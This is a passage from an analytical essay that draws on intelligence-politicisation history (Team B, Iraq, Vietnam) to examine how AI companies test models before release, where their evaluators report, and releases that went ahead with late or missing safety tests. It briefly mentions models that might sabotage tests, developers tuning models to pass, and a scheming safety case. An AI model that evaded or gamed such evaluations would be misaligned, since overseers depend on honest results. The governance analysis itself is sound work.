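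The senators disagreed about what this meant. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for an effort to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a panel set up to find out why past estimates had been wrong should naturally consist of people who disagreed with them. Malcolm Wallop pointed out that official estimates had first judged that the Soviets would not build as many missiles as the United States, then that they were unlikely to build many more. Both judgments were wrong. He argued that nobody could assess the quality of rival estimates without asking which one was right. That is a good test, and by it the official estimates and Team B were both partly wrong.

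President Gerald Ford was mostly passive. Ronald Reagan was challenging him from the right for the Republican nomination, and letting the hawks have their panel was one way to placate them. Rovner found no evidence that the White House told analysts what to write, though his model had predicted more direct pressure, and he calls the episode politicisation by "a sin of omission". Team B is still debated. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of Team B's report and argued that some of the faults the report criticised persist.

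An AI company that invites outside red-teamers faces the same problem. If it chooses only people who expect to find little, or only people who expect catastrophe, its choice partly determines the result, even if it never interferes with their work.

### Iraq, 2002: was there any pressure?

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged in a national estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The nuclear judgement relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes were better suited to artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau also dissented from the wider conclusion, because it saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted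 the programme.

A Senate investigation later sided with the State Department. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the senators found that the CIA had wrongly matched the tubes' dimensions to a 1950s centrifuge design, and that its first reports of tests on similar tubes were misleading and sometimes incorrect. The agencies had also published a shorter version of the estimate without many of its caveats, so the public saw more certainty than officials with security clearances did.

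Whether political pressure caused any of this is still disputed. The Senate committee reported in July 2004 that it had found no evidence that officials had tried to pressure analysts. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reports that Republicans stressed that no analyst had complained of pressure, while Democrats saw ample evidence of intimidation. Some analysts had told the committee they felt a need to emphasise certain evidence over other evidence, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Committee to release critical Iraq investigation*. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found in 2005 that pressure had not changed analysts' judgements, but acknowledged that they had worked in an atmosphere that discouraged scepticism.

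Paul Pillar, who had been the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East, gave a different account in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006. He argued that the administration had already decided on war and used intelligence to justify it. In his view, analysts knew which conclusions were welcome, and this could influence them without anyone giving an order or even noticing. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia, also criticised the official inquiries but gave politics a smaller role. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war had believed much the same about Iraq's weapons, and the CIA had resisted the administration's claims of close ties between Iraq and al-Qaeda, where the pressure was at least as strong. Jervis thought Saddam Hussein's past behaviour made the mistaken conclusion plausible, although the political climate may have made analysts too confident in it.

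Rovner's position lies between these two. He argues that analysts began with false but understandable suspicions and admitted how little they knew. In his account, the administration pressured them in the summer of 2002, when it had to justify a war, and they then presented worst cases as likely. The timing supports him, but as Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says, the shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Rovner himself notes that the shift may have another explanation, since UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998 and analysts had little evidence except Saddam's record.

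Pressure probably did more to raise the analysts' confidence than to create their beliefs. The official findings do little to contradict this, because the investigators mainly asked about direct pressure. Asking analysts whether anyone pressured them is a poor way to detect pressure they may have absorbed without noticing and would be embarrassed to admit. As Jervis pointed out, the investigators had also agreed to leave the policymakers' own role out of their reports.

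### What would count as bending in an AI company?

Companies have ordinary reasons for changing their tests, so a change alone shows very little. The table compares four practices.

| Practice | Legitimate reason | Sign of bending |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing a test's scope | The omitted threat is implausible, or another test covers it | The omission is what brings the result below the threshold |
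| Changing a threshold | Research shows that the old one was in the wrong place | The change follows a bad result, and nobody had proposed it earlier |
| Rewording a summary | Executives need a short version | The caveats disappear but the reassuring number stays |
| Testing a different version | Later changes to the model are small | The released model is more capable, and nobody repeats the tests |

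The first and third practices both occurred in Vietnam. The command omitted the militias to keep the total down, and the final estimate presented the number separately from its explanation. The dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards was also about scope. OpenAI read its framework narrowly, which spared it an obligation, but the framework's ambiguous wording is enough to explain the disagreement.

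Changes to thresholds are easier to follow at Anthropic, which keeps a public log. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause, and it has also revised its capability thresholds several times. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, and split its threshold for automating AI research into two levels. In April 2026 it clarified the research threshold, which readers had found ambiguous. The policy referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, which could have meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the growth of AI capabilities overall. Anthropic chose the second meaning, which is probably harder for a model to reach, and said this did not significantly change the policy. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

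These changes do not all make release easier, and Anthropic gave at least a brief reason for the last two. To judge the changes, outsiders would need to know how close Anthropic's latest models were to each threshold when it made them. In October 2024, Anthropic also disclosed that it had replaced its autonomy test without updating the policy that specified it, and that the policy could be read as requiring an update first. Anthropic believed the new test was stronger, and it may well have been right, but a company that benefits from a new test should not be the only judge of whether it is better.

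A more technical problem is that developers often test an earlier version of a model than the one they release, because they keep training it until shortly before release. In April 2025 the Financial Times quoted a former member of OpenAI's technical staff who called it bad practice to release a model different from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical. Both statements can be true, since a small update usually changes little, but only repeating the test on the released version would show whether that update did.

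### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

The most suspiciously timed change in Anthropic's log narrowed a safeguard eight days before the company announced that the safeguard was in place. Anthropic's policy required a set of protections called ASL-3 once the company could no longer rule out that a model had certain dangerous capabilities. One half of ASL-3, the security standard, is meant to stop people from stealing the model's files. Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders this standard did not have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On that date, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state, and to all insiders whom a state had compromised. On 22 May the company announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place for Claude Opus 4, as Crouse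 (2025) reports in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*.

The effect depends on who counts as sophisticated. Anthropic still promised to guard against basic insider risk, but it defined this as risk from employees without access to the systems that process the model's files. The standard therefore no longer required protection against employees with that access, who are best placed to steal the files.

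Critics argued that this was far too weak for a model that might help automate AI research. They also suspected that Anthropic could not meet the old standard and had changed it just in time to avoid breaking its own policy. They acknowledged that other companies had made weaker security commitments.

Anthropic called the change a minor revision, and it could reasonably claim to be acting cautiously. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company chose to launch Opus 4 under a higher standard than it was sure the model needed. A defender could add that ASL-3 was mainly intended for threats such as terrorists and criminal hackers, and that stopping a trusted engineer is much harder and belongs in a stricter standard.

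This defence would be more convincing if Anthropic had narrowed the standard months earlier. With eight days to go, the company was cautious about what the model could do but made one of the resulting obligations easier to meet. Public evidence cannot establish its motive. An internal message showing that the security team expected to miss the old standard would support the critics, while an old draft with the new wording would support Anthropic. Historians can be confident about Vietnam because they have Abrams's cable and sworn testimony from the officers involved, much of which emerged many years later.

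A second complaint from the same month is weaker. Anthropic's original 2023 policy promised to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force when Opus 4 launched did not define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had changed how the safety levels worked, and the company later pointed out that it did define the capability thresholds that would trigger ASL-4. Anthropic had dropped the promise seven months before the launch, so there is less reason to connect the change with Opus 4. But the main version history did not mention the removal, which readers could find only in a marked-up copy of the policy.

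### What employees have said

Employees could fill some of these gaps, but their public accounts from 2025 and 2026 are mostly indirect. In December 2025, Wired reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI after warning colleagues of a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocates. Other people close to the company told Wired that it had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. OpenAI said it had only broadened the research team's work. The case resembles the indirect signalling Rovner describes, although it concerned economic research rather than dangerous capability tests.

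Korbak and the other safety researchers OpenAI dismissed described another such signal, the fear among their former colleagues. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) similarly argues that firings and the loss of security clearances are teaching analysts at American intelligence agencies to stay silent. Even a justified dismissal can send this signal, since the remaining staff may not know the reasons for it. None of these accounts describes anyone changing a dangerous capability result to suit a launch. Accounts of this are rare, perhaps partly because people are afraid to speak, but perhaps simply because it seldom happens.

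### When alarm is the convenient answer

Team B shows that some people want a frightening answer, and organisations can want one too. In the 1950s the US Air Force warned of a "bomber gap" with the Soviet Union and used it to argue for more B-52s. Army and navy intelligence officers, whose services would not get the bombers, were deeply sceptical. A safety team's budget and influence may also grow with the danger it reports. Neither this incentive nor a launch team's interest in selling a model means that the team's claims are wrong.

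Critics have made the same charge against whole companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would benefit it. Others regard warnings about dangerous models as marketing, because saying that a model can break into a browser makes it sound more valuable to customers. The charge is plausible when warnings are vague and require nothing of the company, but less so when a developer gives up revenue, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Limiting access to a model is harder to interpret because it restricts sales but can also make the model more desirable.

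Commercial incentives push findings in more than one direction. A developer may gain by exaggerating what its model can do, which attracts customers, and by exaggerating how well its safeguards work, which lets it release the model. An alarming capability score is therefore weak evidence that the same company has been honest about its safeguards.

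## How close should those who test be to those who decide?

A company can protect its evaluators from commercial pressure by keeping them away from the people who plan its launches. But evaluators who don't know when a launch will happen, or what the chief executive is worried about, may report an honest finding too late or answer the wrong question. American intelligence officials have argued about this trade-off since 1949.

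### Kent, Kendall and Gates

Sherman Kent, who later drew up the chart of probability words, spent the Second World War in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the main American intelligence agency of the time. In 1945 the government moved the branch to the State Department, which split the branch's researchers among its regional policy offices, where they worked directly for the officials whose policies they were supposed to inform. Kent resigned in 1946 and wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, published in 1949.

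Kent's rule, as quoted by Davis in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, was that analysts should be close enough to policymakers to get as much guidance as possible, but not so close that they lose their objectivity. Kent thought that being too far away was the greater danger, but he still wanted analysts to have their own organisation because he saw no other protection against bosses who wanted a particular answer. Good management could deal with the other problems of working for a policy office, such as a stream of trivial requests.

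Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run a branch of analysts at the CIA, reviewed the book the same year. He agreed that analysts needed guidance but thought Kent had misunderstood their job. In his view, Kent treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine", which analysts only had to read out. Kendall wanted them to identify what the United States could influence. He thought an analyst should list the factors that would decide whether Charles de Gaulle took power, and explain how outsiders could affect them, rather than predict that he would take power in six months. Kendall also complained that analysts never considered alternatives to current American policy, because these counted as domestic matters.

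Davis found little evidence that Kent and Kendall debated much, and he thinks few people at the time agreed with Kendall. But Kendall's argument suits AI companies fairly well, since they can change the systems they assess. An evaluator who followed Kent would report that a model had crossed a threshold, while one who followed Kendall would add that the company could remove most of the risk by withholding one tool. An executive would find the second report more useful, but its author would have proposed a way to launch and might be slow to admit it if the proposal failed.

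While running the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986, Robert Gates argued that analysts had to be "down in the trenches with the policymakers" or their work would be neither relevant nor timely. He had worked on the National Security Council staff, and he complained that the agency's analysts understood foreign governments much better than they understood Washington. Some policymakers shared his frustration. In 1987 the diplomat Robert Blackwill told a class of CIA managers that he never read their analysts' papers, because the analysts did not know what he was trying to do.

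Many analysts resisted Gates and cited Kent in their defence. Their fears had some basis, since some of them saw Gates's heavy editing as political pressure. The argument continues today. fp21, a group that wants to reform American foreign policy, proposes placing analysts inside policy offices, partly because reports that go through several layers of managers cannot keep up with events.

### What does distance actually change?

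Stephen Marrin, a former CIA analyst who studies intelligence, has examined the usual assumption that moving analysts closer to policymakers makes them more influential and less objective. In a 2017 article on why strategic intelligence has so little influence on American foreign policy, he argued that policymakers make their own assessments, drawing on their own sources, experience and advisers, and usually trust themselves when they disagree with analysts. If he is right, moving analysts closer will increase their influence only a little. An AI executive who has used a new model for weeks will also have a view of how dangerous it is, and will weigh a safety report against that view.

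There is little evidence on whether being closer to decision-makers makes assessments more or less accurate. *Theoretical Reasons for Variations in the Intelligence-Policymaking Distance* (Lamanna, 2011) compares Britain and the United States. British intelligence officers and policy officials assess the outside world together, while American agencies write their most important estimates without the policy departments. Both countries wrongly concluded that Iraq had active weapons programmes, so neither arrangement prevented the error. But the two countries share so much intelligence that they could easily have made the same mistake under any arrangement.

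Lamanna also suggests that causation may run the other way. He argues that leaders have more reason to distort intelligence in countries with less secrecy, a less centralised political system and a larger government, and that such countries respond by keeping analysts further from decision-makers. If so, a simple comparison could make separation look useless or even harmful, because the most separate agencies would also be under the most pressure. The same problem would affect a study of AI companies, where a developer that created an independent safety team after a scandal might look no more honest than one that had never needed such a team.

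A more obvious practical problem with complete separation is that an evaluator who presents a score and leaves cannot correct an executive who misreads it later in the discussion. At the start of Richard Nixon's presidency, the director of central intelligence had to leave the room when the discussion turned to policy. According to Lamanna, this proved unworkable because the officials who stayed kept needing intelligence.

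A regular place in the decision process may matter more than physical or organisational closeness to the people who decide. President Dwight Eisenhower held planned National Security Council meetings, and intelligence estimates regularly went into the briefing books. Officials therefore had a reason to read the estimates and help the analysts get them right. John F. Kennedy worked more informally, and Davis writes that the analysts were often "a day late and a dollar short".

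### The bureau that was close and independent

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research shows that analysts can work near policymakers without telling them what they want to hear. The bureau reports to the secretary of state and works alongside the department's policymakers. Its analysts spend an average of 14 years on their subjects. In 2002 it was the agency that dissented from the estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

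The bureau's closeness to Powell had some effect. Before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003, the bureau reviewed a draft of his speech and marked 38 claims as weak or unsubstantiated. Powell's team removed 28 of them. But he kept the claim about the aluminium tubes, while acknowledging that experts disagreed. The bureau did not stop the war, because the president made the decision and drew on many other advisers. The bureau had also wrongly accepted that Iraq probably had chemical and biological weapons.

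In 1963, the bureau used the Pentagon's own statistics to argue that the war in Vietnam was going badly. Defence officials complained, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk promised that his department would not issue military appraisals without first asking for the Pentagon's views. The bureau kept its analysts and its reporting line, but a more powerful department had gained a say in what the bureau could circulate.

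In an AI company, which executive the evaluators report to therefore matters as much as how close they are to that executive. A safety team may have an excellent relationship with the head of research, who can get a test repeated or a safeguard improved. But if the chief executive decides on the launch and listens mostly to the head of product, the team is in much the same position as the bureau in 2003.

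### Too distant for warnings, too close for reassurance

Kent returned to the problem in lectures after he retired, and his later view is more useful than looking for one correct distance. Davis, in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, reconstructs it from Kent's pencilled notes. Kent thought warnings tended to fail because analysts and policymakers were too far apart, while judgements about a rival's intentions could fail because the two groups were too close.

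Kent considered a warning complete only when the recipient had heard it, believed it and acted on it. Analysts dread missing an important event, so they warn too often, and policymakers know this. Policymakers also have much more work to do after a warning. Kent reckoned that even a minor crisis in a small country could occupy 100 officials with meetings, drafts and cables. His main remedy was for analysts and policymakers to talk to each other more.

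His best example of excessive closeness was the September 1962 estimate that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Most of the president's advisers agreed with it, including his four most important experts on the Soviet Union. Kent said an estimate that begins as a three-to-one bet gradually turns into a plain yes or no in readers' minds. That belief is hardest to change when analysts and policymakers share it.

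An evaluator who has just found a dangerous capability needs quick access to an executive who trusts them. But if evaluators and executives have agreed for a year that their models cannot sabotage a test, they need a sceptic who never shared that belief. One team can't easily do both jobs, because the working relationships that lead executives to trust its warnings also make it harder to question the beliefs they share.

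### Where AI companies put their evaluators

A developer can put its evaluators in at least four places. Real companies combine them.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the product organisation | Early access to the model and the launch plans | The evaluators' manager wants to launch |
| Separate safety team under an executive | Its own priorities and methods | The executive can reorganise it or cut its resources |
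| Safety function that reports to the board | A route around the chief executive | Directors have less time and technical knowledge |
| Internal audit | Checks the safety team as well as everyone else | Usually reports after the decision |

Few people publicly defend the first arrangement. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers keep the teams that assess models separate from the teams that build them, and some bring in other staff to check the assessors' methods. The Forum also describes separating the assessors from the people who make the final decision. This gives technical experts some protection from project pressures. It also leaves a named person responsible for accepting the remaining risk, which matters because sharing that responsibility among everyone may leave nobody accountable in practice.

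Some developers also write down their methods and scoring rules before a test, which makes them harder to adjust afterwards. The Forum warns that this is sometimes undesirable because testers often discover an experiment's flaws only while running it. The Forum's members are AI developers, so its report is good evidence of what they consider normal but weaker evidence that these practices work.

The same report shows why separation cannot be complete. Research and assessment teams often work together to predict which training runs will produce a large jump in ability. Testing a model that is close to a threshold can take a couple of weeks, and longer if the first results are worrying. Even an independent team has lost much of its influence if it first hears about the model a few days before launch.

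Google's published documentation for its Gemini 2.5 models describes a sensible compromise. People outside the development team run a separate set of safety tests. They tell the developers the general findings but keep the test prompts to themselves, so the developers cannot tune a model to pass. The two teams can therefore discuss what went wrong without spoiling the next test.

OpenAI's history shows how fragile a separate team can be. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control very capable AI. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. In October 2023 the company had also founded its Preparedness team to test for catastrophic risks. It moved that team's first head to other work nine months later, and in December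 2025 it was advertising for a new head. According to the disputed 2026 report, OpenAI disbanded this team too and divided its work by subject.

There can be good reasons for each change, and placing biology and cybersecurity specialists closer to the relevant research may improve their tests. But Kent wrote that a working relationship between analysts and policymakers takes "a great deal of conscious effort" and tends to disappear when the effort stops. Every reorganisation breaks some of the similar relationships between evaluators and executives. An executive who has learned over two years that an evaluator does not exaggerate will not immediately trust a replacement as much.

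In 2025 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, belonged to the policy department under the co-founder Jack Clark. This kept the team away from product deadlines but close to colleagues who use evidence of danger to argue for regulation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is closer to the people who build the models. In October 2024 the company gave that job to Jared Kaplan, who is also its chief science officer. He is unlikely to misunderstand a finding and has the authority to act on it, but he would sometimes be judging his own department's work.

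### A line to the board

Reporting to someone above the chief executive is an old idea. Lamanna quotes Nizam al-Mulk, an eleventh-century Persian minister, who wrote that informers should answer only to the king. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve adopted a milder version, requiring the chief risk officer of a large bank to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. This lets the officer still advise on daily decisions and makes it hard for the chief executive to stop bad news from reaching the directors.

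AI companies have only partly copied this design. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic was the only one of twelve developers to describe an executive risk officer in detail, although G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general announced that the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board could require safeguards and even halt a release that met the company's own risk thresholds. The committee could hardly use that power if it learned of a disputed finding after the launch. It could use it much more easily if the head of safety had a duty to brief it before each major release, without the chief executive present.

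Executives may speak less openly to a colleague who briefs the board, and may exclude that person from early discussions of a launch. Directors could also receive so many concerns that they stop paying attention. A duty to report only serious disagreements is therefore probably better than a duty to report everything.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and other companies often organise risk management into three "lines of defence". Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, has proposed that AI developers do the same.

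1. The first line consists of the people who create the risk. In an AI company these are the researchers and product teams. They are responsible for building a safe model, which includes testing it and fixing what they find.
2. The second line consists of specialists in risk, safety and compliance. They set the rules for testing, help the first line to follow them, and challenge its conclusions. They usually report to senior management.
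3. The third line is internal audit. Its staff build nothing and approve nothing. They check whether the first two lines are doing their jobs, and they report to the board.

Suppose a product team tests a model for cyber abilities and its score falls just below a threshold. The safety team asks for another test with better tools, and the score rises above the threshold. The two teams then agree on a safeguard, and the company launches the model. An internal auditor would later check whether the safety team had enough time, whether the company tested the version it released, and whether the summary that went to the chief executive mentioned the second score.

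These questions would expose several of the ways a finding can be distorted. Unlike an outside reader of a system card, an auditor can compare the original data with the summary to see which caveats disappeared, and can check whether anyone had proposed a new threshold before the bad result came in. Schuett adds that internal audit could give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and give employees somewhere to take their concerns.

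Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues give a stronger reason for such checks in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They argue that test results alone cannot justify releasing a system that could cause severe harm, and that the company also needs evidence about how it did the work and whether it can be trusted to do it well. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices already follow this principle. An aircraft maker has to show that its factory and inspectors are reliable, because one successful test flight is little evidence that the next aircraft will be safe. The argument is at least as strong for AI, where a developer may test one version of a model and release another.

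Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows people down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last problem may be the hardest to fix. Few people can judge whether a team has brought out everything a model can do, and most of them already work for a developer, often on the team that an auditor would have to inspect. Auditors also tend to work over months, while companies may decide on a release within days, so auditors are better placed to improve the next decision than to stop the current one.

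The collapse of Barings, a British bank, shows that even a timely and correct audit may not be enough. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, both made trades and ran the office that recorded them, which allowed him to hide his losses. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors warned of this danger and recommended that he give up some control over the records. Managers did not carry out the recommendation, and in February 1995 the bank failed with losses of more than £800 million. The auditors were independent enough to see the problem and close enough to describe it precisely, but nobody made sure that managers either separated the two jobs or explained to the board why they had not.

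## When have AI releases gone ahead unchanged despite warnings or missing tests?

Five AI releases between 2022 and 2026 drew criticism because safety work was missing, late or disregarded. The public evidence on them is less damning than the evidence on Barings, whose managers received a specific warning months before the bank failed. It does not show, for any of the five releases, that evaluators reported a model over a dangerous capability threshold and an executive released it anyway. The cases still illustrate more ordinary ways a release can go ahead before a finding has much chance to change it.

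A developer may release a model unchanged because it has no finding when it decides, because the finding arrives too late to use, or because it has the finding in time but gives other evidence more weight. Critics often treat these three failures as one, but each needs a different remedy. Running a missing test or starting a late one earlier won't persuade an executive who already has the result and trusts the user ratings more.

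| Release | Date | What went wrong | Main step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing, India | Late 2022 | No finding: the test began before the required review | Producing the finding |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | No separate finding published | Producing the finding |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Late: about a week of tests before a fixed launch date | Interpreting it |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Late: results published six weeks after release | Passing it on, in this case to the public |
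| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | Outweighed by favourable user ratings | Believing it |

### A test in India without approval

Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021. According to Microsoft, the two companies defined capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product.

In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. On 23 November a user there reported hostile replies (Fortune, 2023). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made the case public in a June 2024 New York Times report, reprinted in the NZ Herald. He said he had been told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. In his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

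Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that an investigation published by The New Yorker in April 2026 supported Kokotajlo's account, that Microsoft has since confirmed it tested GPT-4 in India, and that OpenAI had advised against the test. If it did, Microsoft went ahead without the review and against at least an informal warning.

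The information also failed to reach OpenAI's directors. One of them, Tasha McCauley, found out when an employee took her aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, according to a New Yorker account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, Altman told the directors the same winter that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

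Microsoft had already exposed the public to the model before the reviewers approved it, so their review could no longer serve its purpose of preventing the first release. The later approval may still have been a careful judgement, and hostile replies are much less serious than help with a weapon.

### Does a Pro version need its own tests?

OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together on 5 March 2026. Pro costs much more and takes longer to answer. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, but does not cover Pro.

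Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, argued that OpenAI's Pro model was probably the best available for several dangerous kinds of work, including some biological research. ("SOTA" means state of the art.) They could find no published safety tests of it and suspected, without proof, that OpenAI had not run a full set internally either. They had noticed the gap earlier, when they accidentally ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version. The run cost $6,000 in computing and produced noticeably higher scores. GPT-5.2 Pro, launched in December 2025, had no system card of its own.

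OpenAI treats a Pro version as the same model with more computing time. It appears to work through a problem several times in parallel and select the best answer. When OpenAI released o3-pro, it referred readers to the o3 system card because the two shared an underlying model. For GPT-5, it called the ordinary version's results "strong proxies" for the Pro version's and did not repeat most of the tests. A reader of Mahajan's post pointed out that OpenAI had not explicitly said that later Pro versions use the same model as the ordinary ones, although its documentation implied it.

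There is a good case for this position. An attacker can approximate a Pro version by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having another model pick the best response. If the ordinary model is safe against this method, the Pro version should be too. Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post after readers told them about OpenAI's earlier explanations. They also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's existing safeguards covered it.

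However, the argument holds only if the original tests measured what the model can do with many attempts, and GPT-4 Turbo's results on software flaws show how much extra attempts can matter. Under its framework, OpenAI aims to test models at their most capable settings. It acknowledged in the GPT-5 system card that parallel computing can raise some scores. Because GPT-5 was close to the High threshold in biology, OpenAI also tested the Pro version in that area.

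That exception suggests that the ordinary version's results are a good enough proxy only when they are far below a threshold, rather than just below it. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in cybersecurity, so a better score from Pro would have changed the classification only if it approached Critical. OpenAI could have answered most of the criticism by publishing how far away Critical was. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, similarly argued that if the company had skipped a full assessment of o3-pro because the results would barely change, it should have said so.

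Google handled a comparable feature more cautiously in 2025. Its Deep Think mode lets a model consider several hypotheses before it answers. Google did not treat the underlying model's results as sufficient for this mode. In its *Gemini 2.5* announcement, Google said it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice because the mode was "defining the frontier".

### One week to test GPT-4o

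GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. In July, The Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that testers had compressed their evaluations into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter said that some safety staff had felt pressured to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The article also reported that the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

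But a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed beforehand and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had initially held back some multimedia features for further safety work. OpenAI also reported that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the model's risks.

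The fallback is a better defence than the claim that a week was enough. Because of it, the party did not commit OpenAI to releasing the newest version, and a bad finding was much easier to accept. But it depended on someone recognising a problem in time, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. A dramatic failure might still have triggered the fallback, but an ambiguous score that needed another laboratory test would have been much harder to handle before the launch date.

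Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and neither side described an alarming result. The case is therefore evidence of a weak process, not of a dangerous release. The two accounts also agree more than the headlines suggested. The preparedness team's representative said, "Let's not do it again," and OpenAI promised to allow more time.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing model card

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its term for a system card. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no card because the release was "experimental", according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns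 to halt the development of more powerful AI.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, listed tests for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Google promised a separate report soon, and added the results to the card on 9 May, more than six weeks after the model's release. The model had solved 75 of 76 easy autonomous hacking challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and one of 13 hard ones. Google concluded that it had reached an alert threshold in cybersecurity.

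Google sets an alert threshold well below the level at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm, to give early warning. Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached that higher level, so the result did not call for withdrawing the model. It planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. On the published evidence, this response was proportionate, but nobody outside Google could judge it for six weeks.

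It is less clear when Google itself had the result. The April card included the dangerous capability tests in a list of evaluations "held prior to release". In the May card, Google dropped those words, described the tests in a separate section, and explained that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach the higher level. Under its method, Google assumes that if one model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the dangerous level. Google could therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing the new tests and still followed its framework.

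The wording change may have been ordinary editing, but neither card shows that the people who approved the release had seen the cybersecurity result. According to both cards, an internal council made the decision after reviewing a different set of tests, which mainly checked whether the model followed Google's content policies.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google said it was honouring those commitments and that its testers included the UK AI Security Institute. But Google told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it in March. Any findings from the institute could improve later versions but could not affect the initial release decision.

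Google had already called the accusation that it broke its promises "inaccurate", Fortune reported in April. Its strongest argument was probably that it could change or withdraw an experimental model that ran on its own servers. But anyone could use the model for free, so calling it experimental did little to limit who might misuse it. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, which would make clear that experimental releases like this one count.

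Like Google, OpenAI has published safety documents late or not at all. It released its Deep Research tool weeks before the system card, and published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". But a late document is weak evidence that the testing was late, because executives may have read the results long before the public did.

### When user ratings outweighed testers' doubts

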